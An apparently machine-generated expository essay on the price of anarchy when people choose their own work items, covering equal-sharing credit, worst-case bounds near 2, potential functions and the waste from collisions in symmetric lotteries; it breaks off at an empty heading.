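# How much effort is wasted when individuals, not a coordinator, choose what to work on

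## The comparison and the measures of waste

Game theorists, economists and computer scientists have all studied what happens when people choose their own work. Each person chooses alone from a fixed set of items, such as open research problems, places to look for a missing aircraft, or parts of a program that may contain bugs. The attractive items tend to draw a crowd while others get nobody, so the group achieves less than it could with a different division of labour. To measure the loss, researchers compare the total value that people achieve by themselves with the total under an imagined coordinator, who divides the same people among the same items to make the total value as large as possible.

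### The basic model

There are n people and m items, and each item has a value. In the simplest version, each person picks one item, and an item yields its full value as soon as one person works on it, so a second person adds nothing. The coordinator tries to maximise the coverage value, which is the total value of the items that have at least one person working on them.

People care about their own reward, so the model needs a rule for rewarding them. Most of the literature starts from the equal-sharing rule, under which those who succeed at an item split its value equally. Scientific credit is the usual example, though an imperfect one, because two groups that publish nearly the same result at nearly the same time probably each get more than half the credit they would have received alone, as Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) point out in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*.

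*Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) models people who each have a budget of effort to divide among several projects, as a researcher divides a working week. More effort produces a better submission, and better submissions make the project more valuable, but a given improvement never adds more value when others have already put more into the project. This condition holds when a project's value depends on the total quality of all submissions, with diminishing returns, or only on the best submission. It also holds in the simple version, where returns drop to zero after one person.

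### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The standard prediction of what people will do by themselves is a Nash equilibrium, an allocation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between two items; many games have several.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed comparing the worst of these equilibria with the best outcome a planner could arrange, and called the result the coordination ratio. Their motivation was the Internet, where users and service providers act for themselves and no authority manages the traffic. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, which became common, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) adopted it in the journal version of the paper. When people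 produce value, the price of anarchy is the coordinator's value divided by the value of the worst Nash equilibrium. When they incur costs, such as delays, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the coordinator's cost. A ratio of 1 means no waste, and a ratio of 2 for values means that people choosing for themselves may produce only half the value a coordinator could achieve. Some authors report the inverse, 1/2, instead of 2.

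Why the worst equilibrium? Earlier work had mostly looked at the best one, and that is a reasonable thing to do if people can somehow steer themselves towards it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted the loss that comes from having no coordination at all. Their smallest example makes the difference plain. Two senders each have one unit of traffic to send over either of two identical links. If they take separate links, the busier link carries one unit, and neither sender wants to move. But it is also an equilibrium for both to toss a coin. Half the time they collide and one link carries two units; half the time they don't. The busier link then carries 1.5 units on average, against 1 for the coordinator, so the price of anarchy is 3/2. Adding more senders never pushes it higher as long as there are two identical links, though with more links it grows slowly and without limit. (For the coverage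 problems above, the ratio under equal sharing never exceeds 2.)

The ratio for the best equilibrium is called the price of stability, a term from Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. It equals 1 in the two-link example, because the separate-links arrangement is both an equilibrium and the optimum. This ratio matters to a planner who can only make suggestions, because the best equilibrium is the best plan that people will stick to without enforcement.

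Textbooks usually introduce the price of anarchy with two roads from a suburb to a station. One road always takes an hour. The other is short but narrow, and driving it takes a number of hours equal to the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and drives for an hour. A coordinator who sent half the drivers each way would cut the average to 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that no road network has a higher ratio if there are many small drivers and travel times rise linearly with traffic.

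The road example comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, whose 1920 version used carts and gave no numbers. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou meant it to show that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, not to make a point about congestion. Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the good road would charge a toll that removed the waste. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

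### Two people, two items

In an example with values instead of delays, Ada and Ben each choose between an item worth 10 and an item worth 4, under the equal-sharing rule. If Ben works on the 10, Ada earns 5 by joining him and 4 by taking the other item. If Ben works on the 4, she earns 10 by taking the 10 and 2 by joining him. Ada therefore takes the 10 whatever Ben does, and by the same reasoning so does Ben. Their total value is 10, while a coordinator would have got 14, so the ratio is 1.4. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is also 1.4.

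Ada and Ben do not lack information, and talking wouldn't help, because whoever agreed to take the item worth 4 would gain by breaking the agreement. In the example of the two links, by contrast, a short conversation solves the problem. If the smaller item were worth 6 instead of 4, an agreement to split up would hold, because 6 is more than the 5 either would get by breaking it. They would still have to settle who takes which item.

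Effort is wasted when what a person earns differs from what they add. Economists call the amount a person adds their marginal contribution, meaning how much total value would fall if their effort were removed. With Ben already working on the item worth 10, Ada's marginal contribution there is zero, and the 5 she earns is 5 that Ben loses. On the other item she would have added 4 and earned 4. Pigou argued more generally in *The Economics of Welfare* that self-interest tends to equalize the private returns from different uses of resources, but equalizes the returns to society only where private and social returns are the same.

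One measure of waste is the share of value lost, here 4 out of 14, or 29%. (For a ratio r the share lost is 1 − 1/r.) Another is the share of effort that is redundant, meaning that it adds less where people spend it than it would add on another item. It makes sense to count the smallest number of people who would have to move before no redundant effort remained, which here is one person out of two, or 50%. Judging people one at a time would count both Ada and Ben as redundant, since the total would stay at 10 if either of them left, even though only one has to move. A third measure is the number of items covered, here one out of two.

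These measures can come apart badly. Suppose there are three people and three items, worth 10, 4 and 3.

| Who works where | Total value | Value lost | Redundant effort | Items covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person on each item | 17 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Two on the 10, one on the 4 | 14 | 18% | 1/3 | 2 |
| All three on the 10 | 10 | 41% | 2/3 | 1 |
| One on the 4, two on the 3 | 7 | 59% | 1/3 | 2 |

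Two people on the 10 and one on the 4 is an equilibrium under equal sharing. The last row has the same share of redundant effort and covers the same number of items, but its total value is half as large. The last row also has less redundant effort and covers more items than putting all three people on the 10, even though putting all three on the 10 produces more value. In real work, an observer can often count how many teams are on a problem, or how many problems have no team, without knowing what the problems are worth. These counts are at best a rough guide to lost value, which is what the price of anarchy describes.

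### When a second attempt is worth having

So far one person has been enough to finish an item, but this is mostly not true of research and search, because people fail. Carmon and colleagues describe a model, originally from Kleinberg and Oren, in which each person working on an item succeeds independently with some probability, and the item pays off if at least one of them succeeds. If the item is worth w and everyone has the same chance p of success, then k people working on it produce an expected value of w(1 − (1 − p)^k).

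One person therefore adds wp. A second person makes a difference only if the first fails, with probability 1 − p, and the second succeeds, with probability p, so the second adds wp(1 − p). A third adds wp(1 − p)², and so on.

Suppose now that each attempt by Ada or Ben, on either item, succeeds half the time. One person on the item worth 10 adds 5 in expectation. A second person there adds 2.5, but would add only 2 on the item worth 4. The coordinator now sends both to the 10, for an expected total of 7.5 against 7 for splitting up, so the overlap is not waste. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the coordinator doubles up whenever 10(1 − p) is more than 4, that is, whenever p is below 0.6.

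Ada and Ben, meanwhile, both choose the 10 at every value of p. So the same behaviour can be wasteful or ideal:

| Chance of success per attempt | Both on the 10 | Coordinator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 14 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.00 |

Ada still expects to earn more than she adds to the total. At p = 0.8, she expects to earn 4.8 from the 10, because she keeps everything if she alone succeeds and half if both she and Ben do. Her marginal contribution is 1.6, and the other 3.2 is money Ben would have earned without her. As p falls, they are less likely to both succeed, so she takes less from Ben, until a coordinator would also put her on the 10.

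The fact that two laboratories are working on the same problem doesn't show that either is wasting its time. That depends on how likely each is to fail and on what the alternatives are worth. The second attempt adds wp(1 − p) if the two laboratories' chances of success are independent, which is a strong assumption. If both use the same method, and the method either works on this problem or doesn't, the second attempt adds nothing, however low p is. If they use methods that tend to fail in different circumstances, it adds more than wp(1 − p).

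When people can divide their effort, overlap is closer to the norm. Suppose Ada and Ben each have one day to spend, and an item yields its value times the square root of the days spent on it. The coordinator would put about 86% of the two days into the item worth 10 and the rest into the item worth 4. The item worth 10 would then get about 1.7 days, so both people must work on it.

### What the coordinator benchmark takes for granted

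All these comparisons use a generously idealised coordinator. Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) describes the centralised solution as one where each agent is told exactly what to do and must do it. It adds that someone has to enforce the plan and that centralised systems tend to be more vulnerable to failure. The price of anarchy leaves out these drawbacks. In the 10-and-4 case, a manager leaves the pair worse off than crowding did if meetings and supervision use up more than 4.

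The comparison also depends heavily on people obeying the coordinator. To reach the coordinator's total of 14, someone must work on the project worth 4 while preferring the one worth 10. If the coordinator could only give advice, Ada and Ben would ignore it and the total would be 10.

The benchmark uses the true value of every item and the true abilities of every person. Bachrach and colleagues compare outcomes with this benchmark even when each player's abilities and budget are private and others know only their probability distribution. No manager in that situation would know enough to find the best allocation. The benchmark also sets no limit on computing power. If everyone has the same chance of success at a given item, the best allocation is easy to find by assigning people one at a time, each to the item where one more person adds most. If people differ, the problem is NP-hard in general,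 which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose this kind of benchmark to isolate the loss from lack of coordination, because computer scientists already had ways to measure the losses from not knowing the future and from limited computation. The benchmark is useful for theory, but it gives only an upper limit on what a real manager would gain by taking charge, and a real manager can easily do worse than no manager. If the true chance of success is 0.5 but the manager believes it is close to 1, the manager splits Ada and Ben between the two items and gets an expected 7. Left alone, they would have produced an expected 7.5.

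## Worst-case proofs: equal sharing loses at most half the value

Ada and Ben lose 29% of the coordinator's total when their items are worth 10 and 4 and every attempt succeeds. The loss varies with the number of people and the items' values and difficulty, but under the equal-sharing rule it never exceeds half, that is, the price of anarchy is at most 2.

### Scientists choosing projects

Much of the interest in this bound comes from a model of scientific credit that the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren presented in 2011 and published in full as *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2022). This is the model described earlier in which attempts can fail, with projects as the items and equally shared credit as the reward. Ada and Ben have been equally good at everything so far, but in the full model scientists can differ in their chance of success at each project.

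Suppose Ada has an 80% chance of solving a problem worth 10 and Ben has a 50% chance. If both work on it, at least one succeeds 90% of the time, so the expected value is 9. Ada solves it alone 40% of the time and alongside Ben another 40%. They split the credit equally when both succeed, so her expected credit is 4 + 2 = 6, and Ben gets the other 3. Their marginal contributions are smaller. Without Ada the expected value would be 5, so she adds 4. Without Ben it would be 8, so he adds 1.

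Kleinberg and Oren proved that the price of anarchy in this game is at most 2. If everyone has the same chance of success at any given project, it is at most 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of scientists. They were more interested in redesigning the credit so that self-interested scientists reach the optimum, but the bound applies without any redesign.

The factor-of-2 bound is older than the model. Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved it for a broad class of games, with applications to choosing sites for facilities, routing traffic and running auctions. In these games, an extra person never reduces the total value and adds less when more people are already there. Each person earns at least their marginal contribution, and total earnings never exceed the total value. The project game meets these conditions.

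In the games in *Covering Games* (Gairing 2010), a set of slides on a 2009 paper, each person chooses a whole bundle of items from a personal list of permitted bundles, as a software tester might choose one of several test suites that each check many parts of a program. Vetta's bound applies to these games under any sharing rule that gives a lone person the full value of an item, never gives out more than that value in total, and never raises anyone's share when more people choose the item. Equal sharing is one such rule, and in the worst case it loses half the value.

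### The proof when every attempt succeeds

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026), a study of a search problem with sixteen boxes, includes a short proof for the case where every attempt succeeds. The coordinator's plan sends each person to a different item, with worthless items added if there are fewer items than people. Let OPT be the total value of the plan and W the total value of some equilibrium. The proof compares what people earn in the equilibrium with what each would earn if they alone moved to their own item in the plan.

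Suppose the plan assigns Ada an item worth v. If nobody works on it in the equilibrium, she would earn the full v by switching to it. If somebody does, she would share it with at most n − 1 others and earn at least v/n, so she would fall short of v by at most (1 − 1/n)v.

Now add this up over all n people. Shortfalls happen only on items that the equilibrium already covers, and those items are worth at most W altogether. So

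total earnings from moving ≥ OPT − (1 − 1/n)W.

In an equilibrium nobody gains by moving, so people's actual earnings must be at least this large. Under equal sharing the actual earnings add up to exactly W, because the people on each item split its full value between them. Therefore W ≥ OPT − (1 − 1/n)W, and rearranging gives

OPT ≤ (2 − 1/n)W.

The proof works even if nobody knows the coordinator's plan, because in an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching to another item, including any item in the plan.

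The bound is 1.5 for two people, so the ratio of 1.4 in the 10-and-4 example is close to the worst possible. The ratio would be exactly 1.5 if the smaller item were worth 5. The bound for ten people is 1.9.

### Four people and one tempting item

The bound of 2 − 1/n cannot be lowered. Suppose four people choose among one item worth 4 and four items worth 1 each. If all four work on the big item, each earns 1. Each would also earn 1 by moving to a small item, so nobody has a reason to move, and the total value is 4. A coordinator would leave one person on the big item and send the other three to separate small ones, for a total of 7. The ratio is 7/4, which equals 2 − 1/4.

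These people are indifferent between the big item and a small one, so a little goodwill would be enough to move some of them. If one person moves, the total rises to 5 and the result is also an equilibrium. Lowering the value of each small item to 0.99 removes the indifference. Each person's share of the big item is then at least 1 whatever the others do, so all four choose it, and the ratio is 6.97/4, or about 1.74. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is also about 1.74, and helping people settle on a better equilibrium can't reduce the loss.

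### Lotteries and learning

The same argument covers much more than people who settle on fixed choices, because it uses the equilibrium condition only in the last step. The inequality about total earnings from moving holds for every allocation of people to items, stable or not. Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist, named this kind of argument smoothness. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, starting from any allocation with value W, the sum of what each person would earn by switching alone to the coordinator's plan is at least λ·OPT − μ·W. The price of anarchy is then at most (1 + μ)/λ. The game above is smooth with λ = 1 and μ = 1 − 1/n, as Nakajima points out.

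The bound also holds when people choose by lottery. Suppose Ada and Ben face two items worth 1 each, and both toss a coin to choose. They collide half the time, so the expected total is 1.5, against 2 for the coordinator. The inequality holds for each of the four possible allocations, so it holds for their average. If Ada's lottery is an equilibrium, she earns on average at least as much as she would by always going to her item in the plan. The last step of the proof therefore works with averages in place of fixed amounts, and the coordinator's total is still at most 1.5 times the expected total. The actual ratio here is 1.33.

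Almost the same bound holds when the same people face the same items round after round and adjust their choices by trial and error. A learning rule has "no regret" if, over many rounds, a person using it earns on average about as much as they would have by always choosing the best single item. Simple rules achieve this, for instance by gradually shifting towards items that would have earned them more in the past. The choices may never settle down, but the proof requires only that Ada and everyone else do about as well as if they had always gone to their items in the plan. If each person's average earnings fall short of this by a small amount ε, then OPT is at most (2 − 1/n) times the average total value, plus nε.

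This is reassuring because people rarely calculate equilibria. It also partly deals with false beliefs. If four items are each worth 1 and everyone wrongly believes that one of them is worth 5, all four people choose it and the ratio is 4, above the supposed limit of 1.75. People who learn from what they earn would drift away from that item.

However, the items have to stay the same from one choice to the next. This is reasonable for drivers choosing a road each morning, or for people answering questions on a website where similar topics come up every day. It is much less reasonable for open research problems, because a solved problem is no longer available. A scientist chooses a few dozen projects in a career, each time from a different list.

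### Why people can settle down at all

A bound on stable allocations would be of little use if none existed, but under equal sharing there is always at least one. The argument goes back to the economist Robert Rosenthal in 1973. Some other games have no equilibrium unless players randomize. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to change.

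The potential of an allocation is the sum, over all items, of w(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), where w is the item's value and k is the number of people on it. When Ada joins an item and becomes the k-th person there, the potential rises by w/k, which is what she earns. When she leaves an item where she was one of k people, it falls by w/k, which is what she gives up. So whenever somebody gains by moving, the potential rises by the amount they gain. There are only finitely many ways to assign people to items, so the potential can't rise forever, and eventually nobody can gain by moving.

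In the 10-and-4 example, the potential is 10 + 5 = 15 if Ada and Ben both take the 10, 10 + 4 = 14 if they split up, and 4 + 2 = 6 if both take the 4. The total value in these cases is 10, 14 and 4. Selfish moves raise the potential until it reaches 15, with both on the 10, but total value is highest when they split up.

The potential also works when attempts can fail and people differ in ability. Each item's term becomes the expected value of w(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), where K is the number of people who succeed at the item. If Ada joins, she changes the sum only when she succeeds, and she then adds w divided by the new number of successful people, which is her share of the credit. Kleinberg and Oren's model therefore always has a stable allocation too.

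When each person picks a single item and every attempt succeeds, people can reach a stable allocation by choosing one at a time, each taking the item that gives them the most value at that moment. When people choose bundles of items and the values may be very large, Gairing shows that finding a stable allocation is PLS-complete. This means it is as hard as a class of local-improvement problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general, so a long sequence of selfish moves may not end in any reasonable time. The bound applies to no-regret learners even if they never reach a stable allocation.

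### People with different abilities

When people differ, the coordinator may want to send several of them to the same item, so the proof above no longer works as it stands. Bachrach and colleagues adapt an argument by Vetta, which is easiest to follow with a thought experiment.

The proof starts from an equilibrium with value W and gives everyone a twin with the same abilities. The twins arrive one at a time, and each goes to the item where the coordinator would have sent the original. Once all have arrived, the total value is at least OPT, the value the coordinator would achieve, because the twins alone would produce that much. The twins therefore add at least OPT − W in total.

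If Ada herself moved to the item her twin joins, she would work alongside no more people there than her twin does, since she would leave her old place and the earlier twins would not be around. Because of diminishing returns, she would add at least as much value as her twin. She would also earn at least what she adds, because under equal sharing a person who succeeds alone gets the full value and a person who succeeds with others still gets a share. So if we add up what each person would earn by moving while everyone else stays put, the total is at least OPT − W. In an equilibrium no one gains by moving, so people's actual earnings, which total W, are at least this much. Hence W ≥ OPT − W, and OPT is at most 2W.

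The proof that people get at least half the value of the best allocation only requires that such an allocation exists, so it holds even though finding one is NP-hard when people differ.

People choosing for themselves therefore compare better with a practical coordinator than with a perfect one. Gairing's games include a classic problem in which everyone can choose from the same list of bundles, and the task is to cover as much value as possible. A simple method, which repeatedly adds the bundle that covers the most new value, always comes within a factor of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, of the optimum. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that, under a standard assumption about computing, no fast method guarantees anything better. On the hardest problems of this kind, the guaranteed factor is 2 without a coordinator and 1.58 with a coordinator limited to fast methods.

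### Dividing a budget of effort

The twin argument also works when people divide a fixed budget of effort among several projects, as Bachrach and colleagues show. Every equilibrium still keeps at least half the optimal value if each person earns at least their marginal contribution to every project.

Whether this condition holds depends on how the reward is divided. Splitting a project's value equally among everyone who took part can break it. If Ada does nearly all the work on a joint project and Ben adds a token effort, an equal split gives Ada half, although almost all the value would vanish without her. Sharing in proportion to the quality of people's work satisfies the condition when the project's value depends on total quality with diminishing returns. Giving the whole reward to the best submission also satisfies it when only the best one counts.

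The result also holds when people don't know one another's abilities or budgets, as long as these are independent and everyone knows how likely each possibility is. Ada can't consider moving to her place in the coordinator's plan when that plan depends on facts she doesn't have. She could instead draw imaginary colleagues at random using the known probabilities, work out the best plan for them, and follow her part of it. In an equilibrium she must do at least as well as she would with this strategy, which is enough for the proof.

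Letting people divide their effort among projects does not improve the worst case. In one example, n people face one easy project and n − 1 hard ones, and they share each project's value in proportion to the quality of their contributions. The easy project yields nearly all its value after a tiny amount of work. The hard ones are worth a great deal, but one person's whole budget achieves only a small part of that value. In the only equilibrium, everyone spends their entire budget on the easy project, because a share of its value is worth more than what they could achieve alone on a hard one. The best possible total value can then be arbitrarily close to 1 + (1 − 1/n)² times the equilibrium value. This factor is 1.81 for ten people and approaches 2 for large groups.

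The loss is small if all projects are equally hard, even when they are not equally important. Projects are equally hard if a 1% increase in total quality raises the value of each by the same percentage. Bachrach and colleagues show that when value is shared in proportion to quality, any equilibrium without lotteries reaches at least 94% of the optimum, so the ratio is at most about 1.06. The loss can also be zero. In the earlier example with square-root returns, if Ada and Ben each put 86% of their day into the item worth 10, neither gains by changing, and the coordinator would choose the same division.

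All of this assumes that people have a fixed amount of effort to give. Suppose instead they can work as much as they like, at a cost of 1 per unit, on a single project that yields the square root of the total effort. The best total effort is 1/4, for a net gain of 1/4. But each person considers only their own share of the yield, and working more increases that share partly by shrinking other people's, so together they work too much. With two people the net gain falls to 3/16, and with ten it is less than a fifth of the optimum. With n people, the ratio of the optimal net gain to the actual one grows roughly as n/2. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the ratio stays bounded. For costs that rise with the square of effort, it is at most 3.

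### Where the guarantee fails

The proofs require that total earnings not exceed total value, which may not hold for scientific credit. Carmon and colleagues consider the extreme case where every finder gets full credit. Suppose there are n scientists and n projects that anyone can complete, all worth 1 except for one that is worth slightly more. Each scientist's credit doesn't depend on what the others choose, so they all choose the slightly better project. The total value is then about 1, while a coordinator would get about n by assigning one scientist to each project.

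A small penalty for sharing hardly helps. Suppose that a sole finder gets full credit, and that each finder gets 90% of it whenever there is more than one. If one project is worth slightly more than 1/0.9 and the others are worth 1, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to work on the most valuable one. With ten scientists, the best assignment is worth about 9.1 times as much as this equilibrium. Keeping 90% of the credit looks quite realistic when there is one rival, but the trouble arises because the tenth person to join also keeps 90%. Carmon and colleagues suspect that many groups rarely pile onto the same project precisely because credit falls much further when they do.

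The other problem is that an extra person can do harm. This is normal in radio, where two devices that transmit on the same channel at the same time drown each other out. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, October 2026) studies this case. ("Bandits" are slot machines, a traditional model for choosing among options with uncertain payouts.) In its model, each device has something to send only part of the time, and a channel produces value only if exactly one of the devices assigned to it is active.

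Suppose ten devices are each active half the time, and there is one good channel and one nearly worthless one. Every device prefers the good channel, where the ten almost always collide, so the expected payout is 10/1,024 of the channel's value, or about 1%. A coordinator would put one device on the good channel, another on the bad one, and silence the rest, for an expected payout of about 50%. With n devices, the coordinator's payout is at least 2^(n−1)/n times the equilibrium payout. That ratio is about 51 for ten devices and grows without limit as n increases. Everyone choosing the good channel is the only equilibrium in which no device randomizes its choice of channel, so the price of stability is just as bad.

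Arroues-Paykin and colleagues also show that the ratio is close to 1 if the channels are about equally good, each device is rarely active, and there are not too many devices per channel. For 100 devices that are each active 1% of the time on ten equal channels, their bound is about 1.01. For 5,000 such devices, the bound is nearly 12 and the true ratio is about 11, because the coordinator would tell most of the devices not to transmit. The coverage model is protected from such large losses because a redundant person there wastes only their own time.

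### How much the worst case says about ordinary cases

A bound of 2 holds for every possible set of values, including sets that may never occur. One could object that the examples that reach the bound are contrived, and that the loss in ordinary cases could be anything from nothing to half.

There is a good deal in this. In the example with four people, one item worth 4 and four smaller ones, the ratio depends heavily on what the smaller items are worth:

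| Value of each smaller item | People on the item worth 4 | Total value | Coordinator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4.75 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.38 |
| 1 (worst equilibrium) | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 1.46 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.21 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 1.00 |

The worst case occurs when the small items are worth as much as possible without drawing anyone away from the crowd. The loss is smaller if they are worth much less, because ignoring them loses little value, or if they are worth more, because people start to take them.

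Failure also softens the worst case, at least in small groups. Carmon and colleagues derive a bound for equally able people that depends on the chance of success. Suppose four people crowd onto a project worth 16, and each attempt at any project succeeds half the time. They produce 15 in expectation, or 3.75 each. If the other projects are worth 7.5, a lone attempt at one of them also earns 3.75, so nobody moves. The coordinator would keep two people on the big project and send the other two elsewhere, for 12 + 7.5 = 19.5. The ratio is 1.3, and this is the worst that four people can do at these odds. When every project has the same chance of success, the worst ratios are:

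| Chance of success per attempt | 4 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.68 |

When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, a few people can waste very little effort, because almost every extra attempt is useful. A hundred people can still waste a lot.

Carmon and colleagues also simulated 50 researchers choosing among 100 projects, using no-regret learning rules on randomly generated problems. For equally able researchers, adding a penalty for being beaten to a result improved the average outcome by more than 10% and brought it close to the optimum. This suggests that equal sharing alone lost roughly a tenth of the value, far less than half. But nobody knows how the values of real research problems are distributed, so the problems generated for the simulations may not be typical.

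The loss in a particular case can be far smaller than in the worst case, as a queueing model shows. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) models users who send jobs to servers of different speeds and want short waiting times. It measures cost instead of value, so the 2 − 1/n bound doesn't apply. In one example, two users each send 4 jobs per unit of time to two servers, which can handle 8.5 and 0.6 jobs. Together they send 7.66 jobs to the fast server, slightly more than the optimal 7.63, and the total cost is 0.3% above the optimum. In a variant with fewer jobs, they don't use the slow server at all, and the loss is 0.4%.

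The same paper proves that the price of anarchy in this model is unbounded. The bad cases have one fast server, many very slow ones, and almost no spare capacity. With 100 servers running at 99.5% of capacity and many small users, the selfish cost is about 29 times the optimum. The unbounded result and the 0.3% figure both apply to the same system, and which one matters depends on how heavily loaded the servers are.

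For equal sharing, the gap between the extremes is much smaller, and this is the best argument for caring about the worst case. Someone deciding whether to appoint a coordinator usually doesn't know what the items are worth, who is good at what, or which equilibrium people will end up in. The bound requires none of this information. If credit is split and an extra person does no harm, even a perfect coordinator could at most double the total. If every finder gets nearly full credit, or if people get in each other's way, this limit doesn't apply, and the possible gain from coordination is much larger.

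## Exact calculations when nobody has an assigned role

The bound of 2 − 1/n applies to the worst equilibrium, but many of these games also have an equilibrium with no waste. For example, suppose Ada and Ben choose between items worth 10 and 6 under equal sharing. Once they choose different items, neither has a reason to switch, and they get the coordinator's total of 16. But each would rather work on the item worth 10, so their total depends on how they decide who works on which.

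### Why people may fail to split up

Suppose Ada and Ben choose at the same time, have the same information and can't talk. Any reason for Ada to take the 10 is also a reason for Ben to take it. They can end up on different items only by chance, or because something outside the game sets them apart, such as a convention that the older person gets the better item. Coordinating is harder in large groups. Ten people can take one each of ten equal items in 3,628,800 equally good ways, and they would all have to settle on the same one.

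Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, study only the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same rule, usually a lottery over items. They disregard the many equilibria in which people play different roles, arguing that choosing among them takes coordination, which a large group of animals or simple devices may lack. Nakajima also concentrates on the symmetric equilibrium. Assigning roles is part of what a coordinator does, so a model without roles shows how far rewards alone can spread people out.

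People who meet repeatedly can do better. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) analyses a game in which two players each claim a prize of 2 or a prize of 1, and both get nothing if they claim the same one. In a single round, identical players can only randomise. Over many rounds, they can randomise until they claim different prizes, then use that outcome to assign roles. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, had already shown how players with identical preferences can use such precedents to stay coordinated. The rule for assigning roles matters a great deal, as Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, found for similar games. If whoever first gets the 2 keeps it for good, both players hold out for it, and very patient players average only about 1 per round. If they take turns, they have little reason to hold out at the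 start and average close to 1.5.

This doesn't help people who choose once, or who face new rivals each time. But most researchers have specialities, reputations and equipment that can serve as labels, so the symmetric equilibrium probably overstates the waste among people who know each other's work. It may understate the waste among identical computer programs, because it assumes that everyone can randomise. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same instructions always make the same choice, as Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. When they asked language models to give a different answer from a copy of themselves, the two answers still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people.

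### Two people with the same lottery

To find the symmetric equilibrium for the items worth 10 and 6, let q be the probability that Ben takes the 10. If Ada takes the 10, she earns 5 when Ben also takes it and 10 when he doesn't, which averages 10 − 5q. If she takes the 6, she earns 6 when Ben takes the 10 and 3 when he doesn't, which averages 3 + 3q. She is willing to randomise only if the two averages are equal, so q = 7/8. By the same reasoning, Ada must also take the 10 with probability 7/8.

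Both take the 10 with probability 49/64, they split up with probability 14/64, and both take the 6 with probability 1/64. The expected total is therefore

(49 × 10 + 14 × 16 + 1 × 6)/64 = 11.25.

The coordinator gets 16, so the ratio is 1.42, although an equilibrium with no loss also exists. The expected total is the same without anyone choosing at random if seven people in eight always go for the bigger item, one in eight always goes for the smaller, and Ada and Ben are drawn at random from this population.

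The odds of 7/8 are also the wrong odds for the group:

| How Ada and Ben choose | Chance that each takes the 10 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium under equal sharing | 7/8 | 11.25 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 12 |
| Best lottery that both can use | 5/8 | 12.25 |
| Coordinator | One on each item | 16 |

Of the 4.75 that they lose, 3.75 comes from having no roles, since no common lottery can do better than 12.25. The remaining 1 comes from equal sharing, which draws each of them to the 10 too often. (A sole-finder rule would lead them to exactly the best lottery.)

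### The cost of collisions

When all items are equally valuable, equal sharing doesn't distort how likely people are to choose each item, and the whole loss comes from people choosing the same item. Suppose n people choose among n items worth 1 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone picks each item with probability 1/n. Each person misses a given item with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n people miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The expected total value is therefore n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n), compared with n under a coordinator.

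As n grows, (1 − 1/n)^n approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. A large group therefore leaves about 37% of the items untouched, and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

| People and items | Share of items covered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 68% | 1.46 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.58 |

Collisions do less harm when the numbers of people and items differ. With twice as many people as items, a large group covers about 86% of the items, and the ratio is 1.16. With half as many people as items, collisions are rarer and the ratio is 1.27.

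If the items have different values, people could choose at random among the n most valuable ones. Collet and Korman observe that this lottery always achieves more than 1 − 1/e of the coordinator's total, so the best common lottery loses less than 37%. The equilibrium under equal sharing can be worse. For example, if four people choose among one item worth 4 and four items worth 0.99, all four choose the item worth 4, and the coordinator's total is 1.74 times theirs.

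The factor of 1.58 also limits how much people can gain by coordinating their lotteries without changing anyone's odds. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026) describes this limit, known as the correlation gap, for any value with diminishing returns. The gain is often far smaller. If Ada and Ben kept their odds of 7/8 but arranged never to take the 6 together, their expected total would rise only from 11.25 to 11.5.

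### The ideal free distribution

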